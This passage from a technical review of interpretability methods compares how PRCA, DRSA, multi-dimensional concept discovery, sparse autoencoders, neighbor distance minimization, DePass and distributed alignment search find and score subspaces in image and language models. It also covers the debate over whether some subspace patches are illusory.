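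The neuron groups were also a weak baseline. Chormai and colleagues built them with NetDissect, the method that Zhou and colleagues used to match channels to labelled concepts. They assigned every channel to its best-matching concept, even when the match was poor, and grouped the channels by concept. With Shapley values, these groups did worse than random subspaces. They ranked the concepts by relevance per channel but did not use relevance to group the channels, so the scores do not show how well groups of whole neurons would do if chosen for relevance. A fair test would search for such groups with DRSA's own objective, which the benchmark does not do.

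To test how much DRSA gains from knowing how the model responds, the researchers replaced c, which carries that information, with the activations a in the objective. The score worsened from 2.81 to 3.20 on VGG16 with LRP and stayed at 1.96 on NFNet-F0. Most of DRSA's advantage over random subspaces therefore comes from finding structure in the activations, with a smaller and less consistent gain from using the model's response.

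Some of the other measures are too close to what the methods optimise to count as independent evidence. PRCA directions had the highest total relevance, which PRCA is designed to maximise. DRSA scored best on a measure of how much the heatmaps differ in the pixels they highlight, at 7.24 compared with 2.16 for random subspaces, but that mainly shows that its optimisation worked.

Patch-flipping changes the image and runs the full network, so it tests whether a heatmap highlights pixels that the prediction depends on. It doesn't test how the network would behave without the subspace.

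Chormai and colleagues also tested PRCA on VGG16 with images altered to mislead an explanation method. They made tiny changes to photographs of Tibetan terriers so that the ordinary heatmap resembled one from an unrelated image, while the output stayed nearly the same. Across 50 images, the heatmap from the first PRCA direction remained closer to the original than to the false target. This robustness faded when they used more PRCA directions, and they tested only one class.

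### Subspaces from clusters of activations

Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, object to the requirement that subspaces be perpendicular. Training does not particularly push a network to represent a dog's head and its fur in perpendicular subspaces. Their method allows subspaces of any size, at any angle to each other, and finds them without attribution scores.

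The method begins by collecting activation vectors from many images and positions. Sparse subspace clustering then tries to write each vector as a combination of as few other vectors as possible. If some vectors lie on one line and some on another, it can write a vector as a multiple of a single other vector from the same line, but not of any vector from the other line. The algorithm links each vector to the ones used to write it, and uses these links to sort the vectors into clusters. For each cluster, Vielhaben and colleagues apply PCA and keep enough directions to match the cluster's estimated dimension. They add one more subspace for the directions perpendicular to all the clusters' subspaces.

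They score the subspaces at the last hidden layer, where the rest of the network is linear. Let φ be the layer's activations averaged over positions, and let w be the weights for a class. The output is φ·w plus a constant. Splitting φ into a part φ_l for each subspace gives

φ·w = φ₁·w + φ₂·w + … + φ⊥·w

where φ⊥ is the leftover part. Each term is the contribution of one subspace, and conservation is exact without LRP or any similar method. The price is that this exact decomposition applies only where linear operations follow, while DRSA also works at earlier layers.

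Another drawback of subspaces at arbitrary angles is that one subspace's contribution can depend on how the others are chosen. Suppose φ is (3, 1.2), w is (1, 1), and the two concepts are the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Then φ is 1.4 times the first direction plus 2 times the second, and the contributions are 1.4 and 2.8. If (0, 1) replaces (0.8, 0.6), the contribution of (1, 0) rises to 3, although neither the model nor that direction has changed. Perpendicular subspaces avoid this problem. The split must also be unique. Vielhaben and colleagues assume that no two subspaces overlap, but this does not guarantee uniqueness. Three different lines in a plane can meet only at zero, yet a vector can be divided among them in many ways.

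To measure how much of a prediction the concepts cover, they calculate the fraction of w's squared length that lies within the combined subspaces. They call this the completeness score. It is different from conservation, which holds exactly because the leftover subspace has a score of its own. On ten ImageNet classes in a version of the classifier ResNet50, they increased the number of concepts until the score reached 0.5:

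| Method | Average number of concepts | Average dimensions per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse subspace clustering | 4.8 | 44.2 |
| k-means clustering | 2.7 | 74.7 |
| PCA directions | 146.7 | 1 |

Multi-dimensional concepts gave a list about one-thirtieth as long as PCA's. But five concepts with 44 dimensions each occupy more than 200 dimensions, compared with about 147 for PCA. The explanation has fewer parts because each part is larger, and a person still has to work out what a 44-dimensional part represents. Vielhaben and colleagues describe single neurons as the most restricted kind of concept but did not include them in this comparison.

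A high completeness score doesn't guarantee that the concepts are useful. The single direction parallel to w would score a perfect 1 without explaining what the classifier responds to. Vielhaben and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem when a few very large concepts cover the space, so they also compared the angles between subspaces and inspected example images. They judged the k-means concepts too broad and too similar.

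The score also depends heavily on how a network was trained. With five concepts for the "beach wagon" class, the original ResNet50 scored 0.89, while the same architecture trained with a newer procedure scored 0.49. A transformer-based classifier scored 0.84. A short list of concepts that explains one network well may therefore cover much less of another, even one with the same architecture.

### Do subspaces need to be perpendicular?

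Vielhaben and colleagues tested this by removing image regions, in a variant of patch-flipping. They assigned each region to its most active concept, removed the concepts in order of relevance, and plotted the network's accuracy against the fraction of pixels removed. For the perpendicular versions, removing the first concept lowered accuracy, but removing the rest had little further effect. In photographs of golden retrievers, these versions treated the dog as a single concept, while the unrestricted version separated its head from its fur.

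This is evidence against two particular ways of making subspaces perpendicular. One was PCA. The other took the subspaces found by clustering and rotated them one at a time, making each perpendicular to those already chosen. Evidence shared by related subspaces could then be assigned to the earlier ones. DRSA adjusts all its subspaces together and explicitly rewards balance between them, so it might avoid this problem, but Vielhaben and colleagues did not test it.

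*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) starts with directions for labelled attributes in photographs of celebrities, such as "blond hair" and "necktie", which rarely occur together. In VGG16, the original heatmap for each of these two attributes showed negative relevance in the region of the other. The paper reports that making the directions perpendicular greatly reduced this overlap. The new heatmaps are easier to read, but they may be less faithful if the network uses blond hair as evidence against a necktie.

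### What later work changed

PRCA's weakness in the two-neuron example, where it leaves the negative evidence outside the subspace, also mattered in practice. In *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) used PRCA to train small classifiers to imitate part of a large one. They needed a subspace that preserved the large network's decisions among a few classes, such as breeds of domestic cat, so they replaced the output for one class with the margin between the predicted class and the runner-up.

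They then projected the activations of one layer onto the leading PRCA directions and measured the network's accuracy. Unlike patch-flipping, this changes what information the network can use. As they added directions, accuracy rose but levelled off below its original value. It recovered fully only when they included directions with negative eigenvalues. The leading directions favoured two classes that the network already recognised by a wide margin, while accuracy on the other classes was close to zero. The subspace with the most positive evidence can therefore be a poor summary of how a network chooses between classes.

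Their solution adds two terms to the PRCA objective, one for the size of the activations within the subspace and one for the size of the response, so that no direction can have a negative value. Without the centring step they apply to real activations, the direction that scored −5.02 in the two-neuron example now scores +5.02. It still ranks below the other direction, but no longer below a direction that has no effect on the model's output. On the cat classes, about 100 dimensions were enough to restore the original accuracy.

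For training small classifiers, however, PCA was often nearly as good. Replacing the PRCA subspace with a PCA subspace lowered the small network's accuracy from 89.1% to 88.9% on trucks and from 60.9% to 59.3% on images of people. On cats, PCA did better, at 75.1% compared with 73.1%. Most of these differences are within the margin of error. Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues suggest tuning the balance between activations and response for each task. Their experiment measures how well a small network learns, not how faithful an explanation is, but it gives little reason to expect that choosing a subspace for relevance helps much once the subspace has many dimensions.

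*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) covers 500 ImageNet classes, compared with 50 and ten in the earlier studies, and gives each direction a name such as "pointy ears". The names make heatmaps easier to discuss, but each direction still needs a separate test of whether the network uses it.

Two of the original PRCA researchers also helped develop a method that doesn't use hidden-layer subspaces. In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) argue that such subspaces are hard to interpret and cannot be compared between architectures. Their method describes the input as a sum of a few patterns from a dictionary, such as short lines at different angles, and attributes the output to those patterns. An extra pattern contains whatever the dictionary cannot reproduce, so the network still receives the exact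 original input, much as it does with a virtual layer.

The dictionary can contain more patterns than the input has dimensions, and researchers can use the same patterns to compare several networks. The choice of dictionary affects reconstruction error. On handwritten digits, about 10,000 predefined patterns left nearly twice as much error as 800 learned ones. The method also differs from PRCA and DRSA in what it explains. It shows which patterns in an image affect the output, but does not identify any unit inside the network that detects them.

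## Finding and scoring subspaces in language models

Researchers use PRCA and DRSA to find subspaces that matter to a chosen set of classes. But a layer of a language model processes every kind of text, so researchers usually learn a general set of units from a large sample of activations, then score them separately for each prediction. They most often learn these units with a sparse autoencoder.

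### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few learned directions. The language model itself does not change. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out the standard design:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation vector x into a longer list of numbers, z. The function σ, often ReLU, sets many of them to zero. Shi and colleagues call these numbers latents rather than features, because showing that they match the model's own features requires further evidence. The decoder multiplies each latent by its own direction, a column of W_dec, and adds the results to give the reconstruction x̂.

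Training reduces the reconstruction error and, at the same time, a penalty on the latents. A common loss is

½|x − x̂|² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

where every decoder direction has length 1 and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the three-neuron layer, the activations (5, 4, 2) were 6 steps along d plus 3 steps along e. If the dictionary contains both directions and λ is 1, the best latents are 5 and 2, because the penalty pulls each one down by 1. The reconstruction is then (4, 3, 2), which leaves an error of (1, 1, 0).

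Each latent is one-dimensional, but its direction can have a different weight on every neuron. The dictionary usually has far more directions than the layer has coordinates. For example, GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 coordinates, and Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) trained dictionaries of 24,576 directions for it in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*.

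Researchers can score a latent like any other direction, by multiplying its value by the rate at which the output changes along that direction. In the earlier example, the preference for "are" rose at a rate of 3 along d and −2 along e. The latents score 15 and −4, a total of 11, while the output is 12. The missing 1 comes from the reconstruction error. Scores for SAE latents add up to the output only if the explanation includes an error term, which readers cannot interpret.

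The penalty shrinks latents even when this doesn't change which ones are active. Newer designs avoid this by controlling the number of active latents more directly. A Gated SAE calculates separately which latents are active and how large they are. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest latents on each input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so complicated inputs can use more latents than simple ones.

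### Features with more than one dimension

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the circles of weekdays and months mentioned earlier while looking for features that need more than one dimension. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into simpler features. A feature is reducible if its coordinates divide into statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might, or if it is a mixture of simpler features that never occur together, as breeds of dog might be.

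Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a two-dimensional cloud of points comes to each. Their separability index is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates under any rotation. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Their mixture index is the largest share of points that lie close to a single line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. Points around a circle do, because knowing one coordinate always narrows the other to two values, and no line passes near most of the points.

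To find candidate subspaces, the researchers grouped SAE latents with similar directions. For each group, they reconstructed the activations from its latents alone and applied PCA to the result. In GPT-2, three groups formed clear circles, for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century. All three ranked in the top 28 of 1,000 groups on the two indices combined.

They then tested whether models use these circles to calculate, with prompts like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it.

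For the intervention, the researchers trained a linear probe to find a plane in which the starting days lay on a circle. They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire layer did. The plane is therefore enough to carry the starting day, but the test does not rule out copies of the same information outside it.

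A plane found by clustering SAE directions also worked. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the logit (the model's raw score for a token) of the answer for the substituted day exceeded that of the original answer by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the trained probe. When Engels and colleagues used the same two planes in layer 6, the SAE plane still gave a lead of 2.32, while the probe's plane gave none.

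They also found that "very late on Monday" moved the activation towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but interpreted them differently. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activation about as far as clock times did.

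In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to a neighboring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a late–early direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours. When prompts expressed uncertainty between two days, the activations mostly stayed in line with one of the days and moved closer to the center, rather than filling the gap between them.

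These results favor seven separate states arranged in a circle. The plane is still a useful unit because it distinguishes the days and preserves their order, but a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday does not mean "Monday night". Gupta and colleagues studied only days of the week, which are discrete, so a continuous property such as color might behave differently.

### Splitting features and grouping directions

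An ordinary SAE can represent a circle, but it often splits the circle among many latents. If only one direction can be active at a time, with a positive or negative value, the dictionary needs 16 directions to keep the error below 10% of the circle's radius and 158 to keep it below 1%. If latents cannot be negative, the 10% limit requires 32 directions. If two directions can be active together, with positive or negative values, two are enough to reconstruct the circle perfectly.

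Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. For a feature with d dimensions and at most k active directions, where k is less than d, the number of directions needed grows at least in proportion to

(t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

where t is the feature's size and ε is the permitted error. In Dalili and Mahdavi's experiments on synthetic data, TopK SAEs used about 32 directions to cover most of a 16-dimensional feature when 64 latents could be active. With a limit of 32 active latents for all features combined, they used about 647.

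The penalty on latents also encourages splitting. In the three-neuron example, latent values of 5 and 2 give a loss of 8, with 1 from the error and 7 from the penalty. Adding a direction halfway between d and e lowers the loss to 6.66, even though the new direction lies in the plane that d and e already span. The proof behind this example applies to the penalty and not to TopK designs.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that SAEs often combine two ways of representing a curved feature. Some latents are active across the whole feature and jointly span its subspace, while others respond only to one region, so no single latent reveals the overall shape. Clustering latents with similar directions can miss some of those that represent the feature, so they also looked at which latents tend to occur together or exclude each other.

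Another approach builds groups into the dictionary from the start, so that, as with DRSA, the unit is the whole subspace rather than its individual axes. Examples are Dalili and Mahdavi's SASA and the block-sparse featurizers in *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026). The encoder calculates several coordinates for each group and keeps the groups whose coordinate vectors are longest. For example, groups with coordinates (3, 4), (4.5, 0) and (1, 1) have lengths of 5, 4.5 and 1.4. If only one group can be active, the encoder keeps both coordinates of the first group and drops the other two groups.

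On GPT-2 Small, Dalili and Mahdavi compared 4,096 groups of six directions with three kinds of ordinary SAE that had the same total number of directions:

| Measure | Best ordinary SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality kept after substitution | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Full absorption of first-letter features (lower is better) | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Mean absorption of ten concept families (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
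| Accuracy in identifying the member of a family | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The first row measures how well the model predicts the next token when reconstructions replace the original activations. At 100%, it predicts as well as before, and at 0%, it does as badly as when the layer is all zeros. SASA loses 1.3%, compared with 0.3% to 0.4% for the ordinary SAEs. Even small drops can matter on this scale, because zeroing a layer does so much damage. If zeroing the layer raised the model's prediction loss by 8 units, the ordinary SAEs would raise it by about 0.03 and SASA by about 0.10.

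Absorption occurs when a feature's main latents are weak or inactive and other latents represent it instead. For instance, a latent for words beginning with S might be inactive on "snake" because a latent for snakes also represents the initial S. Someone who looked only at the first latent would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the letter.

SASA scored lower on absorption for concept families partly because Dalili and Mahdavi counted a six-dimensional group as one unit but each ordinary latent separately. Identifying a family member, such as which weekday a text mentions, is a fairer test because each method could use up to six directions. SASA's descriptions were less accurate, perhaps because one sentence cannot easily cover everything a larger unit responds to.

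The groups also affect the model's output. In Mistral-7B, removing the subspace of a group for months lowered the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%, while control removals left it at 84.7% or higher. The remaining probability suggests that the group doesn't contain everything the model uses to predict months.

Grouped dictionaries can still split features. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) created synthetic activations from 128 known features, half straight lines and half curved shapes. The best-matching group accounted for 77% of a feature's variance on average, compared with 36% for the best-matching latent of an ordinary SAE. When a group did not capture a whole feature, the feature usually split between two nearly perpendicular groups. Reducing the number of groups to the number of features did not prevent this splitting. A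 new selection rule, which stops overlapping groups from being active together, raised the share of well-recovered curved features from 77% to 90%.

Fel and colleagues report better recovery on their own synthetic data, with groups accounting for 93% to 97% of a feature's variance. Both datasets consist of the low-dimensional shapes that the method assumes, so they don't show how common such features are in language models. Both papers also test block-sparse featurizers on real networks, but only on image models.

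### Different dictionaries from the same model

A dictionary can reconstruct a layer's activations well but contain different directions from another dictionary for that layer. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on activations from 5 million to 500 million tokens. They matched each smaller run's features one to one with those from the largest run. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features matched closely at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million.

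Reconstruction at 25 million tokens was close to the result at 500 million. More data did not consistently reduce absorption or make the features easier to describe. A small run therefore saves researchers a lot of computation if they only need good reconstructions, but they have less reason to trust it for naming particular features.

The features an SAE learns also depend on its starting weights. Ghosh and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds learned substantially different features. Other studies they cite found that the spaces spanned by the features agree more across seeds than the individual features do, and that features that change between seeds contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in subspaces that reappear.

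Bhalla and colleagues suggest this may be because many sets of directions can cover the same circle equally well, so two runs can find different directions within the same subspace. If so, grouped dictionaries should be more reproducible, but Jerpelea and Ananthram's results are mixed. Across ten seeds, a single group almost always recovered straight lines, spheres, helices and tori, but other curved shapes were split between groups in some runs. An attribution to one latent or group may therefore depend on which dictionary the researcher happened to train.

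### Dividing a layer into subspaces

Huang and Hahn (2025) introduced neighbor distance minimization (NDM) in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*. NDM rotates a layer's activations and divides the new coordinates into perpendicular subspaces, without using a dictionary. Together the subspaces fill the layer, so there is no reconstruction error, and scores from Chormai and colleagues' formula would add up exactly. Unlike DRSA, NDM does not use the model's output to choose the subspaces. It also needs no hypothesis about what they contain, whereas supervised methods search for a variable named in advance.

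The method builds on the earlier point that features can share dimensions if they rarely occur together. Some features can never occur together. For example, the previous token cannot be both "the" and "under". Huang and Hahn trained a small network to store two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, with at most one feature active in each group. The network placed the two groups in perpendicular subspaces, while features within a group overlapped.

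To find such subspaces from activations alone, NDM adjusts the rotation R to minimize

(1/N) Σ_s Σ_n dist(ĥ_n^(s), ĥ_n*^(s)), where ĥ = Rh

Here ĥ_n^(s) is the part of activation n in subspace s, and n* is the activation closest to it within that subspace. For example, if a horizontal plane contains three mutually exclusive features and the vertical axis contains two others, the points within the plane lie on three lines, so each has a close neighbor. If the division instead combines the vertical axis with one horizontal axis, the points spread over an area and their neighbors are farther away.

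NDM also has to find the size of each subspace, because the rotation does not determine it. It starts with small subspaces of equal size and estimates the mutual information between them. It then merges pairs that remain strongly dependent and continues training until no pair's mutual information exceeds a chosen threshold.

To test NDM on GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn used variables that earlier circuit studies had located, such as the position of a sentence's subject. They patched one subspace at a time with its value from an input where the variable was different. If a single subspace holds the variable, patching it should produce most of the effect. They measured how concentrated the effects were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 when one has nearly all the effect.

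NDM averaged 0.71 across five tests, compared with 0.56 for clustered SAE features, 0.38 for the better of two PCA versions and 0.21 for random subspaces. The average includes versions of the score that adjust for each subspace's size and variance. Without these adjustments, clustered SAE features beat NDM on two of the tests, 0.73 to 0.63 and 0.74 to 0.50. The NDM results come from the settings that scored best on these same tests, so they are probably somewhat too high.

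Huang and Hahn looked for subspaces in Qwen2.5-1.5B that separate stored knowledge from information in the prompt. They gave the model a false statement, such as "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature", and later asked it to complete the same sentence. It repeated the false answer about 60% of the time. When they replaced the values in one 256-dimensional subspace with those from a version of the prompt about an invented person, for whom the model had no stored knowledge, it gave the false answer 100% of the time.

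Patching the same subspace from a version that changed the name only in the false statement did not change how often the model gave the true answer. A different subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected only how the model used the prompt. This is good evidence that the two subspaces have different roles, although the full circuits are unknown. Even if a reader knows that a subspace this large carries stored knowledge, they still don't know which fact the model retrieved. Huang and Hahn also found no clear meaning for some of the smaller subspaces.

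### Following a subspace to the output

A subspace in an early layer affects the output through many later attention and MLP blocks. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, score its contribution by splitting the residual vector x into two parts and following each part through the rest of the model:

x = Px + (I − P)x

Px is the part inside the subspace and (I − P)x is the rest. DePass first runs the model normally and records its attention patterns, its neuron activations and the scale factors in its normalization steps. It then keeps these fixed while it passes the two parts through the model.

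With a fixed attention pattern, attention only takes weighted sums and multiplies by matrices, so the results for the two parts add up to the original result. MLPs need an extra rule, because a neuron has one activation but both parts contribute to its input. If part j contributes a_j to the input, DePass assigns it this share of the neuron's output:

exp(a_j) / (exp(a₁) + exp(a₂))

The shares add up to 1, so the two parts always add up to the original residual vector. After the last layer, DePass multiplies each part by a token's output weights, and the resulting scores add up to that token's logit.

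This rule for sharing neurons is somewhat arbitrary. If the subspace contributes 2 to a neuron's input and the rest contributes 0, the rule still assigns the rest 12% of the neuron's output. The shares also depend on how finely a researcher divides the activation. When Hong and colleagues traced contributions from input tokens, "Catal" and "onia" scored 6.16 and 1.27 as separate parts but only 6.38 together.

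The DePass paper supports its exponential rule by comparing it with one that divides each neuron's output in proportion to the contributions. On factual questions, removing the 10% of tokens ranked highest lowered the probability of the correct answer by 81% with the exponential rule and 59% with the proportional rule. The exponential rule therefore ranks tokens better in this test, but this doesn't show that its individual shares are correct.

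The evidence for scoring subspaces is weaker. Hong and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize each token's language and used its weights to define a language subspace in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They split the activations at layer 15 into a language part and the remainder, then followed both to the output. On a French prompt about a Dutch mathematician's native language, the language part favored tokens such as "né" and "de", while the remainder favored "Dutch" and "Holland". The separation is plausible, but they did not remove the subspace to check its score.

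DePass can also show which input tokens activate a direction. In one example, an SAE latent for climate change had a value of 15.7 on the word "change". The earlier word "climate" contributed 16.5 and "change" only 0.6, while other words made smaller positive and negative contributions. A display that highlighted only "change" would not show that most of the activation came from "climate".

Because DePass freezes attention patterns and neuron activations, it leaves out any effect the subspace has on them. For example, a subspace might cause the model to attend to "Berlin" in a prompt. DePass would count the information copied from "Berlin", but not the subspace's role in directing attention there.

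The same problem affects neurons. Suppose a neuron is active only when its input exceeds 3, and the subspace and the rest each contribute 2 to that input. The neuron's activation is 4 − 3 = 1, and DePass assigns half of it to each part. But removing either part would reduce the activation to 0.

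## Testing a subspace by intervention

Activation patching can show how a model would respond if a subspace had a different value, because the later layers run normally on the changed activations. DePass scores cannot show this. Researchers can patch a subspace as easily as a neuron, but patching some subspaces changes the output through a route the model does not normally use.

### Patching part of a layer

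A subspace patch involves two inputs. The base input is the one whose prediction the researcher tries to change, and the source input supplies the new value. If h_b and h_s are a layer's activations on the two inputs, the patched activations are

h = h_b + UUᵀ(h_s − h_b)

As before, the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The formula replaces the base input's projection onto the subspace with the source input's projection and leaves everything perpendicular to the subspace unchanged.

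In the three-neuron layer, the activations on "The parents" were (5, 4, 2), which is 6 steps along the plural direction d. Suppose they are (1, 2, −2) on "The parent", which is 0 steps along d. Patching along d subtracts 6d from (5, 4, 2) and gives (1, 2, −2). The preference for "are" over "is" falls from 12 to −6, so the model switches to "is". Patching the whole layer has the same effect, because the activations on the two inputs differ only along d.

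### Learning the subspace

Researchers rarely know the right direction in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a subspace by gradient descent, adjusting U in small steps to reduce an error.

The researcher first writes down a simple causal model of the task, such as "decide whether the subject is plural, then choose the verb". For each pair of inputs, the causal model predicts the answer that the network should give after the patch. With "The parents" as the base and "The parent" as the source, that answer is "is". DAS then minimises

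−(1/N) Σ log p(predicted answer | patched activations)

over N pairs, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the patched network gives the predicted answer.

The original experiments found subspaces that perfectly matched variables for equality and for entailment between words. But the entailment subspace contained smaller parts that represented the identities of the words, so a perfect match does not show that the network represents the variable as a single unit.

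DAS needs the size of the subspace in advance. Boundless DAS, introduced in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the size as well by giving each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the source value to copy.

### A patch that works by the wrong route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange et al., 2024) showed that DAS can find a direction that changes the output as predicted even though the model does not use it.

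Suppose a layer has two perpendicular directions, n and q. The activation along n is +1 or −1, depending on some feature of the input, but nothing later in the model depends on it, so n is causally disconnected. The activation along q would affect the output, but it is 0 on every natural input, so q is dormant. The feature also reaches the output by another route that bypasses this layer. Call its value there s, which is again +1 or −1. The output is

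s + 2q

The base input has n = −1 and the source input has n = +1. Their outputs are −1 and +1. Now patch along v = (n + q)/√2, which mixes the two directions equally. The readings along v are −1/√2 and +1/√2, so the patch adds √2 times v to the base activations, or 1 to each coordinate:

| Patch | n afterwards | q afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Along n | +1 | 0 | −1 |
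| Along q | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Along both n and q | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Along v | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The patch along v produces exactly the output that the model gives on the source input. It does this by using the variation along n to switch on q, and does not change the route that the model actually uses. A researcher who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that v carries the feature to the output.

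### Names and facts in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-2 Small. In their task, the model completes texts such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with the name that occurs only once ("Mary"). Wang and colleagues had already traced the main circuit for this task. Four attention heads (separate units within the attention blocks) in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream. Heads in layers 9 to 11 read this position and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads but seems to contribute almost nothing to the task.

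Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction for name order in that MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both directions on new names and a new sentence template. They also split each direction into a disconnected part and the rest. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space cannot affect anything later. For the residual stream, they estimated the disconnected part from the weights the name-copying heads use to read it.

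The main figures below show how much each patch reduced the correct name's lead over the other name. At 0% the lead is unchanged, and above 100% the other name is ahead. The figures in brackets show how often the patch reversed which name was ahead.

| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| Learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
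| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% (0.0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |

The MLP results resemble the example. Patching the learned direction had a substantial effect, even though patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the correct answer. Removing the component of the direction that has no effect by itself eliminated most of the direction's effect. In the same test, the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all its effect. The MLP's output also depended only weakly on name order before the patch changed it.

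The most informative check used an MLP with random weights. The researchers left the real MLP in place and added only the change that a patch caused in the random MLP's output. DAS found a direction with a larger effect than the direction it had found in the real MLP. The success of DAS therefore depended mainly on the MLP's position in the network rather than on anything the MLP had learned.

Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be common in MLPs that lie between two communicating parts of a model. Such an MLP receives the feature from the residual stream, so its neuron activations usually vary with the feature. Some combination of its neurons can also write to almost any residual direction, including the one that later layers read. DAS can therefore produce the problem by combining an activation direction that varies with the feature and one that writes to the direction later layers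 read.

Makelov and colleagues found a stronger version in GPT-2 XL, using 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. A direction trained on one pair could switch the model's answer from "Paris" to "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP did almost nothing. They also proved that each of these patches has an equivalent small edit to the MLP's weights. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that do not seem to store it.

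They recommend searching in the residual stream and checking how a direction gets its value. Along their residual direction, only the four heads known to write name order had outputs that differed between the two orders.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard these directions as discoveries about representations spread across many neurons. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the paper it answers.

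The layer in the example could also be described as containing two active directions instead of a disconnected one and a dormant one. Let u be the direction (n − q)/√2. On every natural input, v and u have equal readings and opposite effects on the output, so they cancel. Patching v alone breaks the cancellation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) discuss this possibility in a longer version of their paper, but consider it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a precisely balanced pair.

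Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part can reject good directions. In their example, three neurons have activations x, 0 and x, and the output is twice neuron 2 plus neuron 3, so neuron 3 carries the signal. The part of its axis that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along this part keeps only 20% of the effect. But the patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and this one has a length of about 0.45. Rescaled to (0, 0.89, 0.45), it keeps 100% of the effect, so neuron 3 passes. In a footnote to their reply, they incorrectly state that rescaling would make the result worse. They are still right that a faithful direction can have a disconnected part, and the warning sign is an effect that depends on that part.

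Their criticism of the 4.2% reversal rate is partly right. By the usual standard for DAS, a rate that low means the method failed to find the variable. But a name's lead can also change a lot without changing the answer. If the two names have probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495, changing them to 0.5025 and 0.4975 halves the lead in logits, and the same name stays ahead. Makelov and colleagues respond that changing a single component seldom reverses an answer when several heads share the signal. That is reasonable, but it means this experiment is better evidence of a misleading partial effect than of a misleading success.

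The factual experiment changed answers, but Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. Such a direction may only return the source's answer, and would probably fail on other facts. The objection is valid for this experiment, and Makelov and colleagues themselves suggest that the effect is strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. The objection does not apply to the experiment with names, which used new names and a new template.

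The two groups agree about where GPT-2 Small represents name order. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, DAS reached about 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. Whether "illusion" is a fair word depends on what the patch is claimed to show. A successful patch shows that a direction can influence the answer, but not that the model uses that direction on ordinary inputs, and on this point the original warning still holds despite the reply.

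### Effects larger than the whole

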